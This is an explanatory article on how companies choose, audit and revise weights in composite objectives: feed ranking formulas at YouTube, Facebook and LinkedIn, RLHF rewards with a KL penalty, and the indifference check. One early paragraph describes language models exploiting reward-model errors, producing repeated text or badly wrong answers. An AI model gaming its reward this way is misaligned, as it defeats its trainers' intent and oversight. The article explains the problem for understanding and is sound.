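# How Companies Choose, Audit and Revise the Weights in Their Algorithms' Objectives

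## What a weighted objective is and what a weight does

A weighted objective is a score that a computer system is built to maximise. The score is the sum of several measurements, each multiplied by a number called its weight. Social media companies use such scores to decide which posts a person sees first. AI companies use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. People at the company choose the weights, so they have to decide how many likes a reply is worth, or how much helpfulness to give up for a little more safety. Maximising a score with poorly chosen weights can have side effects, meaning changes that nobody intended.

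In symbols, the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a signal, a measured or predicted quantity, and each w is its weight. The sum S is the composite objective.

On a feed, the signals are mostly predictions about one user and one post, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or share the post. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, describe a linear sum of such predictions as the typical design. They cite a leaked TikTok formula that gives separate weights to the chances of a like, a comment and a play and to the expected playing time, then adds them up. *SurvEval* (2026), a method for scoring whole lists of recommendations, still takes a weighted sum of separate estimates of clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

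For a language model, the signals usually come from reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores any answer and should score the preferred one higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A company with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety has two signals and needs two weights.

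A reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, and a language model trained on its scores alone may exploit the errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The symptoms that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a KL penalty, a weighted term that grows as the model drifts from the version it started as:

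reward = reward model score − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each answer the new model produces, the training code subtracts the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model from the logarithm of its probability under the new one. It then multiplies the difference by λ and subtracts the result from the answer's reward, so λ is also a weight, and it controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. If the new model is eight times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the difference is about 2.1, and with λ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 points of reward.

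### Three places where weights sit

Different people set weights at different points in a company. The ranking formula is the composite objective that orders the posts shown to one user, and it runs each time someone opens the app. The training reward is the composite objective that shapes a language model. Its weights affect the model during training, so changing one afterwards means training again. The success metric is the company-level measure managers use to accept or reject a change to the formula or the model. If it combines several numbers, it has its own weights. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds to outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits per day because these represent the attention they sell to advertisers.

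Companies use experiments to learn how changes to the ranking formula affect the success metric. In an A/B test, engineers give a changed system to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. Because the users were chosen at random, a difference larger than ordinary noise must come from the change. A test of a week or two will miss effects that build slowly, such as people tiring of the app, so companies also keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old system for months. Both methods understate the effect of new weights when publishers adapt to them, because a publisher who rewrites headlines to suit the new weights changes them for every reader, including those on the old system.

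Milli and colleagues report that employees typically choose ranking weights using A/B tests, user surveys and qualitative judgment, and that searching every combination is usually impractical. The success metric therefore strongly influences the ranking formula. If it counts only sessions, a team will tend to keep whatever weights raise sessions, even if they imply a trade-off nobody would openly defend.

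### Two posts and an exchange rate

An invented feed has two candidates for the top position, a friend's holiday photograph and a quarrel about parking. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a share 10, so the photograph scores 1 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.010 = 0.50.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
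| Photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Quarrel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Raising the reply weight from 5 to 10 moves the quarrel to first place, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order changes at a reply weight of 6, where both posts score 0.52.

The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the outcomes they apply to. If a reply has five times the weight of a like, a post can lose five percentage points of like probability, gain one point of reply probability and keep the same score. At ten times the weight, the same gain in replies makes up for a loss of ten points in likes. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes weights the same way in composite indices such as university league tables, where the ratio is the rate at which one indicator can substitute for another.

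Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. If engineers multiply all three weights by ten, every score grows tenfold and the order stays the same. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe the weights as an arrow whose direction matters but whose length does not, so a formula with n weights involves n − 1 real decisions. In RLHF, λ has to be counted as one of the weights. Lambert derives that ideal training would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), up to a constant. If engineers double every reward weight but leave λ unchanged, they therefore halve the penalty on drift relative to the reward, and the model will move further from its starting point.

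### Why the number in front of a signal can mislead

If 10% of views lead to a like and 0.5% to a reply, and both have a weight of 1, likes add 0.10 to the average post's score and replies add 0.005. Doubling a post's chance of a reply then adds as much as raising its chance of a like from 10% to 10.5%. Replies would need a weight of 20 to contribute as much as likes on average. According to documentation that *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes, Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally, and later adjusted them to improve platform metrics. A large weight in a published formula may therefore mostly reflect how rare the signal is.

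Large weights on rare signals also magnify prediction errors, and rare actions leave fewer examples to learn from. Milli and colleagues derive the weights that are best for the user in a model with one user and two competing producers. They call an action value-faithful if the user is more likely to take it on the item the user values more on reflection. The best weight on each signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. If two signals are equally faithful but one has four times the error variance, that one should get a quarter of the other's weight.

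A post's rank depends on how it differs from competing posts, so a signal's average value only partly explains its influence. If likes have a weight of 1 and each second of watch time has a weight of 0.01, the influence of each also depends on how much it varies. When the chance of a like typically varies by 0.05 from post to post and expected watch time by 30 seconds, likes typically move the score by 0.05 and watch time moves it by 0.30. Watch time therefore has six times the influence of likes, with a hundredth of the weight. This influence is the signal's effective weight, which is roughly its weight times its spread. A signal with the same value for every post has an effective weight of zero, whatever its assigned weight.

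Psychometricians gave the idea an exact form in the 1960s. They took the covariance between a weighted signal and the total score, and divided it by the variance of the total. When signals are uncorrelated, each one's share comes out proportional to the square of weight times spread. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third for each. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications account for seven ninths of the variation in the total and the others for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the smaller share, which must be a slip, since the shares of uncorrelated signals add up to one.)

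Even if the dean rescales all three indicators to the same spread, they may still not have equal influence on the total. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. Likes, replies and shares on a feed are correlated in much the same way.

Published rankings have gaps this large between a component's stated weight and its influence. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo measured the influence of each component in the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking. Employers' opinions had a stated weight of 10% but an influence of 24%, while the ratio of staff to students had a stated weight of 20% but an influence of 9%. Rescaling can also shift influence unnoticed in language model training, where some methods normalise rewards by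 their spread.

### Weights, limits and priorities

In a linear sum, strength on one signal can make up for weakness on another. If the chance that a user reports a post has a weight of −20, a post with a 5% chance of a report loses one point, but enough replies can offset that loss. If a hard limit instead excludes every post with a report chance above 5%, no number of replies can bring an excluded post back. The drawback of a hard limit is that a very small difference in report chance can decide whether a post appears, since a post at 4.9% is allowed while one at 5.1% is excluded.

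Under a strict order of priority, the system compares posts on reports and uses replies only to break a tie. Predicted probabilities almost never tie exactly, so replies have almost no effect. Designers can soften the rule with a threshold, so that the system first secures a set level of safety and then pursues performance. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compared such a threshold with a flexible trade-off that leaned towards caution, on a toy problem called BreakableBottles. The flexible version solved the problem faster, which is modest evidence that rigid priorities have a drawback even where safety comes first.

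Weights can also work as votes. Saltelli and colleagues describe a method, dating back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that compares two candidates and gives each signal's whole weight to the one that is ahead on it. With the reply weight at 5, the photograph would get 1 vote for likes and the quarrel would get 15 for replies and shares. The quarrel would therefore come first, although the sum puts it second. The weights in this method do measure importance, but the method ignores the size of each lead.

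A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three answers to a delicate question are scored for helpfulness and safety: one gets 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 and 4. Many people would want the balanced answer. If helpfulness has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the extreme answers always scores at least 5, so the balanced answer loses at every value of w, and changing w can only switch the winner from one extreme to the other. The sum never selects 4 and 4 because a coin toss between the extremes would average 5 and 5, but a person who asks once gets one answer, not the average. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores picks the balanced answer. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares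 formal ways of stating a goal, some of which can express tasks that others cannot.

### The indifference check

A basic check on any weight is to find the trade at which two outcomes score the same, state it in plain words and ask whether a responsible person would accept it. This requires no access to users and no training run. In the invented feed, a weight of −20 on reports and 1 on likes means that twenty likes cancel one report. A person told this will probably ask what the report was about, because some reports concern spam and others concern threats.

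Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this check to rewards that researchers had published for training self-driving cars. They considered three drives: the car reaches its destination, stays parked, or crashes halfway. For each reward they looked for the probability p of arriving at which setting out scores the same as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(arrive) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

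In an invented reward for a car, a full 10 km trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, a collision loses 10, and staying parked earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway scores 40, which is more than it would score by staying parked. If the collision penalty is raised a hundredfold, to 1,000, the same crash scores −950. Driving and staying parked then score the same if the car completes 9.5 trips for every such crash, which is one collision per 100 km. A car that crashes less often than that still scores higher by driving.

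Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, examined 10 of them closely and could do the calculation for 9. Seven of the nine published rewards gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. That estimate is rough, but a gap that large leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply.

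One reason to keep collision penalties light is that a car learning by trial and error crashes often at first, and may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a competent driver, or the collision weight can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The check also depends on how a system discounts later rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which reuses the example of the three drives, treats the reward and the discount factor as together determining which drive ranks higher, so the same weights may pass with one discount factor and fail with another.

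The bad weights most likely came from how people chose them. The researchers behind eight of the publications described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove. This tests a weight only in the situations that the designer happened to watch. One alternative that Knox and colleagues explore is to price every outcome in money, which makes the exchange rates between outcomes explicit. A price for deaths already exists, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

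Shi and Knox adapt the check to set weights, by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. Someone who would take one reply over four likes, but ten likes over one reply, values a reply at between 4 and 10 likes, and the next question can try 7. With more signals, each question is chosen to cut the remaining set of possible weights roughly in half, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of signals. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that people can judge the outcomes they are shown. That is easier with minutes and collisions than with reward model scores, which have no natural unit, so an auditor of a language model would have to find two actual answers with equal totals and ask people to read both.

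## From single measures to weighted sums, 2009 to 2019

Most early recommendation systems ranked by a single measure, so they had few weights to check. In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity, and people who mostly watched cooking videos were shown the latest sports and music. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in 2011, recalls in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that few people watched the recommended videos. Over the next decade the large platforms moved to formulas that combine many predicted actions, mostly because each single measure produced bad results once a system maximised it.

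### Clicks, minutes and stars

By 2011 YouTube's system used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views rose quickly, and the team at first took this for success, as Goodrow told Business Insider in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Then the engineers saw that someone searching for a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try one video after another. The system counted each click as a success even when the video disappointed the viewer.

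YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared recommending videos by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. YouTube made watch time the leading signal but still counted clicks. After the change took effect on 15 March 2012, daily views fell by about 20%, while visitor numbers held steady and watch time rose. Some video makers phoned to say the site was broken, including a man who had left his job to make videos that YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow called misleading.

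YouTube could accept a 20% loss in views only because its managers replaced views as the success metric when they changed the ranking signal. The new metric also suited the business, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements.

Some video makers immediately shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. That August, YouTube warned in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that both tactics could backfire, because its system took into account how a video contributed to the whole viewing session. YouTube search moved to watch time later that year, as Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

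Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people regret some of the hours they spend watching. Goodrow gives the example of staying up late with random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so engineers train a model to predict the ratings and check it against responses held out of the training data.

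Measuring satisfaction is not enough either, since a viewer may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore trains classifiers on the judgments of human raters and demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. The company kept its earlier signals as it made these corrections, so it needed a rule for combining clicks, minutes watched, predicted star ratings, likes and shares.

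### EdgeRank and the move to predictions

Facebook had several ingredients from the start. In 2010 it presented a simplified version of its feed formula, known as EdgeRank:

score = sum over all edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

An edge is an action that connects a person to an item, such as posting, liking or commenting. Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person who acted, weight depends on the type of edge, and time decay shrinks as the edge gets older. Suppose a close friend (affinity 0.8) commented (weight 4) two hours ago (decay 0.5), and an acquaintance (affinity 0.2) liked the item (weight 1) just now (decay 1). Multiplying the three factors gives 1.6 for the comment and 0.2 for the like, so the item scores 1.8.

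In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that engineers wrote the affinity formula by hand. They also set the weight for each type of content by hand, according to how engaging they expected it to be, with photographs above text. The weakness of this method is that the same weight for photographs applies to everyone, including people who would rather read.

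Facebook stopped using EdgeRank around 2011 and turned to machine learning. Lars Backstrom, who managed feed ranking engineering, estimated in an interview for MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. That is too many to set by hand, so most were presumably parameters the model learned from data rather than the few weights people choose for combining its predictions.

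The later design predicts what each user will do with each post. Facebook (2021) published an engineering account of it, in which a post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The engineers chose a linear sum because it is simple and tractable. The average user has more than 1,000 posts available each day. A light model first cuts the candidates to about 500, larger models then score each one, and a final pass applies rules for variety, such as avoiding a run of videos.

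Companies score individual posts even when their real goal is something like how often people come back. Dean Eckles, a researcher at MIT and formerly a scientist at Facebook, explained why to a US Senate subcommittee in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021). Companies measure goals like return visits per user, not per post, and 100 posts can appear in more than 10¹⁵⁶ different orders, too many for any system to try. A weighted sum of predicted actions is a workable substitute for such goals, and how well it works depends on the weights.

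Narayanan points out that engineers had fewer settings to adjust than under EdgeRank, because the models learned for each user whether photographs did better than text. People still chose the weights on types of action, most famously in the points system that Facebook introduced in 2018.

### YouTube's ranking paper of 2019

Google's *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest public description of such a system from this period. It describes how YouTube chose the videos it suggested beside the one playing. Several simpler algorithms first collected a few hundred candidates. A neural network then predicted two groups of user behaviour for each candidate: engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals of suggested videos. The network predicted a probability for yes-or-no actions such as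 likes, and a value for quantities such as ratings.

The system combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication". The paper prints no formula, but a weight that simply multiplied one factor would scale every video's score equally and leave the order alone. The weights therefore most likely act as exponents:

score = (chance of a click)ᵃ × (expected watch time)ᵇ × (chance of a like)ᶜ

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum of logarithms, so it resembles Facebook's formula, but the weights now set exchange rates between proportional changes. If b is 1 and c is 0.5, a video with four times the chance of a like can have half the watch time and still tie. Rare signals no longer need huge weights, because doubling a chance from 0.5% to 1% counts as much as doubling it from 10% to 20%. The drawback is that a proportional error in a tiny prediction changes the score as much as the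 same proportional error in a large one. Facebook cites the opposite property as an advantage of the linear sum, in which an action automatically has little effect on the score if the person rarely takes it.

Zhao and colleagues write only one sentence about choosing the weights, reporting that they tuned them by hand to get the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They do not say how much of one they would give up for the other. Most of the paper is about better predictions, which the team tested on live users. A network that let each prediction draw on its own mix of shared components raised watch time by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network of the same size as the new one gained 0.10% and 1.89%, so size alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in satisfaction. Better predictions can raise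 both metrics even when the weights are already so well tuned that changing them would only trade one metric for the other.

Zhao and colleagues also report that gains measured on past data often did not match results with live users. Engineers therefore cannot reliably choose weights from logs and have to test them on live users.

### One round of tuning by hand

When companies compare candidate weights in A/B tests, they need a rule for picking the winner. According to Eckles, they may combine several metrics into one criterion, or maximise one metric as long as the others do not get much worse.

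In the invented feed from before, a reply has a weight of 5, and an engineer thinks more conversation would bring people back. The success metric is the number of days per month a user visits. Reports of bad posts can rise by no more than 2%, and advertising revenue can fall by no more than 1%. The engineer tests reply weights of 6, 8 and 10, finds that 10 raises reports by more than 2%, and runs a second round with 7 and 9.

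| Reply weight | Days visited | Reports | Revenue | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.08% | +0.4% | −0.1% | Yes |
| 7 | +0.15% | +0.8% | −0.2% | Yes |
| 8 | +0.18% | +1.4% | −0.3% | Yes |
| 9 | +0.20% | +2.4% | −0.5% | No |
| 10 | +0.21% | +3.8% | −0.6% | No |

A weight of 8 has the best result within the limits, so the engineer proposes it. The proposal then goes to a launch review, where managers decide whether to give the change to everyone. Percentages are a poor basis for that decision. If 100 million people each visit on 20 days a month and together file 10 million reports, a weight of 8 adds 3.6 million visiting days and 140,000 reports, or about 26 days for each extra report. A weight of 7 adds 3 million days and 80,000 reports. The step from 7 to 8 adds only 10 days per extra report, far fewer than the average of 26.

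The extra days may be due to chance. With five million users in each group, and visits that typically vary by ten days from person to person, identical groups would differ by about 0.03%, which is the whole advantage of 8 over 7. Careful reviewers would probably choose 7 and keep a holdout to see whether the gain lasts.

So the engineer decides which weights anyone considers, the success metric rules out most of them, and the reviewers accept a trade-off among the rest. The metric has most of the influence, because managers rarely see the weights it rules out. Backstrom described an example in 2013, which Scientific American reported in *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. Facebook had tried showing posts by the same person in the order they were written, regardless of their scores. Engagement fell, and Facebook went back to reworking the idea. Engagement would not have measured whether users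 found the feed easier to follow.

Limits also fail to prevent large total losses when teams apply them one launch at a time. If ten launches in a row each reduce revenue by 0.9%, each stays within a 1% limit, but together they reduce revenue by 8.6%. The same arithmetic applies to reports or survey scores, which usually have fewer people defending them.

People who have worked on these systems dispute the common view that the systems simply maximise engagement. Eckles told the senators that established platforms typically do not aim only at short-run engagement, and that their decision-makers focus on trade-offs between metrics. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on policy at Instagram at the time, make a similar case in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. They write that Instagram puts close friends first in Stories, gives popularity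 more importance in Explore, and uses surveys about entertainment for Reels.

This is believable, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how much the signals other than engagement count. Narayanan agrees that engagement may take up only a small fraction of the code and still calls it the core logic, and both descriptions can be true of the same formula. Neither Eckles nor Arcamona and colleagues give the weights that would answer the question.

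### Asking users, and watching whether they return

A/B tests compare weights that somebody has already proposed, and surveys can suggest the initial ones. Facebook asks people whether a post was worth their time, or how meaningful they found an interaction, and says it uses the answers to decide how much each predicted action should count. In the simplest version, analysts compare the answers with what people did. Suppose 40% of users call a post worthwhile when they did nothing with it, 55% when they liked it and 70% when they commented. A like is associated with a rise of 15 percentage points and a comment with a rise of 30, so a comment starts at twice the weight of a like. A prediction of how a user would answer the survey can also be added to the formula as a separate signal.

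People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't, and a platform has to guess which other users resemble them. To get more careful assessments, Facebook has also paid panelists to rate the items in their feeds, as Eckles notes. Surveys also reveal things that behaviour doesn't show. Arcamona and colleagues mention users who react to a post only to let somebody know they have seen it, which a formula would otherwise count as interest.

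Companies can also fit weights to a long-term measure such as return visits. Simply checking whether people who comment a lot come back more often is a trap, since keen users do more of everything. Past experiments avoid this, because chance decided who got which feed. Suppose one old test added 10 likes and 1 reply per user each month and 0.03 days of visits, while another added 5 likes, 3 replies and 0.04 days. If a like is worth a days and a reply b days, then

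10a + b = 0.03 and 5a + 3b = 0.04

which gives a = 0.002 and b = 0.01. A reply is worth five likes. A real analysis would need many more tests, because each result is noisy, and it would still assume that likes and replies are the only routes by which a feed brings people back.

A test's result can reverse when the test runs longer. Narayanan cites Facebook's finding that more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. A team that fitted its weights to the early weeks would have given notifications a weight with the wrong sign.

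### Automated search at LinkedIn

With two or three weights an engineer can work through a table. With ten, and with user behaviour shifting all the time, the work never ends. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, describe how LinkedIn handed the search to an algorithm. Its feed mixes posts from colleagues with job advertisements and other material, and scores each item as

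score = P(viral action) + x₁ × P(engaged session) + x₂ × P(job application)

LinkedIn made viral actions (likes, comments and shares) the primary metric because it had linked them to later sessions and revenue. The algorithm had to maximise them without letting either of the other two metrics fall by more than 1%. It scored each pair of weights by the viral actions the pair produced, plus a bonus for each of those two metrics that stayed within its limit.

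The search method, Thompson sampling, keeps a running estimate of how likely each pair of weights is to be the best:

1. It begins with pairs spread evenly over the whole range and gives them to different members.
2. Every hour it collects the results and updates the estimate.
3. It then assigns pairs in proportion to their chance of being the best, so that weak settings reach fewer and fewer people.
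4. It keeps sending a small share of traffic to pairs from the whole range, in case the favourite is only a local peak.
5. It stops when the estimate settles.

In one example, the algorithm seemed to be converging after 15 rounds, but a single random try moved the search to a different region, and the result was stable by round 30. Each member's ID determines which pair they receive, so the feed doesn't reshuffle when they refresh the page. Agarwal and colleagues compared the best setting the algorithm found in 36 hours with the best that engineers had found by hand in seven days. They reported better trade-offs from the algorithm and a complete end to manual tuning.

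That last claim seems too strong. *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (KDnuggets, 2020), published two years later, still describes engineers balancing the feed's objectives by adjusting parameters by hand, and presents automatic tuning as the remedy. Perhaps the first system tuned only some of the weights, or LinkedIn added new objectives faster than it automated their weights.

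Facebook's engineers have used a related method, Bayesian optimisation, for noisy experiments. It fits a smooth statistical surface to the results of past tests, accounting for the uncertainty in each, and picks the next weights to test where the predicted result is either high or very uncertain. Both methods reduce the number of experiments needed. Engineers once used their judgement at every step, but that is now replaced by choices that neither method makes, such as whether viral actions should be the primary metric and whether 1% is the right limit.

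### Weights that change from user to user

The systems described so far mostly look for one set of weights for everybody. Facebook was already researching personal weights in 2021, because some people express themselves by liking and others by commenting. At YouTube, shares count for little when they come from a person who shares everything, including videos they would give one star. The director Todd Beaupré says in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that the weighting can also differ for the same person from one moment to the next. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where liking is easier.

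Short-video companies have used reinforcement learning to set such weights. The program takes in a user's recent behaviour, chooses weights for the next batch of videos, and receives a reward based on measures such as how long the user watches and whether they come back. Over many sessions it learns which weights suit which situation. Someone still has to define the reward, and if it combines minutes watched with return visits, they must also decide how many minutes a return visit is worth.

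Other engineers replace the hand-written formula with a model that learns how to combine the objectives into a ranking, as in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2025). People then choose the training target, which defines a better ranking for the model to learn from, instead of choosing the formula.

Signals can also affect a ranking without having any weight in it. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) reports that YouTube engineers trained the model behind its sidebar to also predict likes, dislikes, subscriptions and continued viewing. The model does not use these predictions when it scores videos, but learning to make them improved its other predictions and brought significant gains with live users. The team measured those gains across all of YouTube, since a better sidebar might just take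 viewers from the home page. An auditor who read only the formula that scores videos would not see the four signals. Where weights vary by user and by moment, the indifference check has to sample many exchange rates instead of reading off one.

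## How Facebook set its points for meaningful social interactions, 2017 to 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It measured these with a points system in which a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. The documents describe in unusual detail how Facebook chose the weights, which took little more than a month.

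### Falling engagement in 2017

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, according to memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed for their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook had already changed the feed to place friends and family above publishers, and Digiday's *Facebook changes the News Feed to favor friends and family over publishers* linked that change to a decline in personal sharing as messaging apps such as Snapchat grew.

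A Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the question but "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams came to think that video and other professional material was probably part of the problem, because it took up space that friends' posts might have filled. Facebook therefore based its remedy on a plausible but unconfirmed diagnosis.

### Five likes for a reaction

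In 2017, to get people to interact more, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) as five likes in its ranking formula, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in the Washington Post. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping the like button, so the post must have made a stronger impression. The documents behind the article also show that Facebook tended to put very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. A weight chosen for that purpose is a poor measure of how much readers value a post. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

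In an early message that Nieman Lab (2021) quotes, a Facebook employee playing devil's advocate asked whether the fivefold weight would put more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones in the feed. Facebook's researchers later found evidence that the worry was justified.

The Post's headline singled out anger, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the same weight applied to all five new reactions. This is a fair objection about intent, because a uniform weight is poor evidence of a plan to promote anger. Angry reactions were also rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, love would have contributed about 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion. But site-wide totals can hide a large effect on political posts where angry reactions were common.

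### The point table

In November 2017 the News Feed team decided to make meaningful interactions its goal. According to an internal note of 21 December, the team then had to work out how to use rigorous research to weight a like against a comment in a little over a month. Piccardi and Saveski (2025), in *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms*, refer to a December 2017 memo titled "The story of deriving Meaningful Social Interactions metric weights". The values below are for the first half of 2018 and come from Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which is based on the December note, and from Hagey and Horwitz.

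| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz gives an RSVP 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give it 30 and list a "reply to an invite" separately at five points. They may have seen different versions of the table.

To count as significant, an interaction needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photograph or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. Metz reports a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

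Suppose a woman posts that she is moving to another city. She gets 20 likes, four love reactions, one reshare without text and three significant comments, all from friends. If friends have a multiplier of 1, which is an assumption here, the post earns

20 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 135 points

The three comments account for two thirds of the total. The same responses would earn 67.5 points if they came from members of a shared group and 40.5 if they came from strangers.

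This calculation counts what people have already done. To rank a post for someone who hadn't seen it yet, Facebook used the points as weights on its predictions. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieced together the likely formula from the leaked documents and the company's own descriptions, and calls it his best understanding. It adjusts the usual weighted sum for the viewer's closeness to the person who posted. If a friend has a 20% chance of liking the post, 3% of reacting, 1% of resharing it without text and 1% of writing a significant comment, the score is

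1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.70

For a stranger with the same probabilities it would be 0.21.

The indifference check reveals some odd trades, such as a significant comment from a stranger earning 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. "You should be ashamed of yourself" has six different words and counted as significant, but the one-word "Congratulations!" did not. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told Inverse that conversations between friends were meaningful, in contrast to chats between strangers. The formula discounted strangers' comments, but they could still earn more points than most of what friends did.

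### How Facebook arrived at the numbers

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries by monthly users. It asked what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, which let analysts compare close friends with acquaintances and comments with shares. People cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. According to the December note, the survey "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the company's data scientists had found by other means, and Facebook used it to adjust the weights for relationships.

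The other means included experiments on people who post. Some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and analysts used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. To see how this could produce a weight, suppose that 1,000 extra likes led people to write two more posts, and 1,000 extra comments led them to write 60 more. A comment would then be worth 30 likes. (These figures are invented, and Metz does not report the real ones.)

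An experiment like this is better evidence than a correlation, but it measures only whether feedback gets the author to post again, which was the behaviour Facebook was trying to revive. It doesn't measure whether the exchange benefited anyone or whether other people enjoyed reading it, so a comment that provoked an angry follow-up post would count as a success.

The final table also fits the survey rather badly. People had said the relationship mattered more than the type of interaction, but the type could change the score far more. A significant comment earns 30 times as many points as a like, while an interaction between friends earns about 3.3 times as many as the same interaction between strangers, again assuming a multiplier of 1 for friends. Some of the gap between comments and likes may only make up for comments being rarer. The experiments may also have supported a larger gap than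 the survey did, in which case somebody had to decide which to follow.

Many people told Facebook they put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet Facebook gave a reshare without text five points, the same as an emoji reaction, and a reshare with a few words added 30 points, the same as a significant comment. Narayanan presumes that Facebook wanted to identify posts that might go viral and boost them further, but this would explain the 30-point reshare better than the five-point one.

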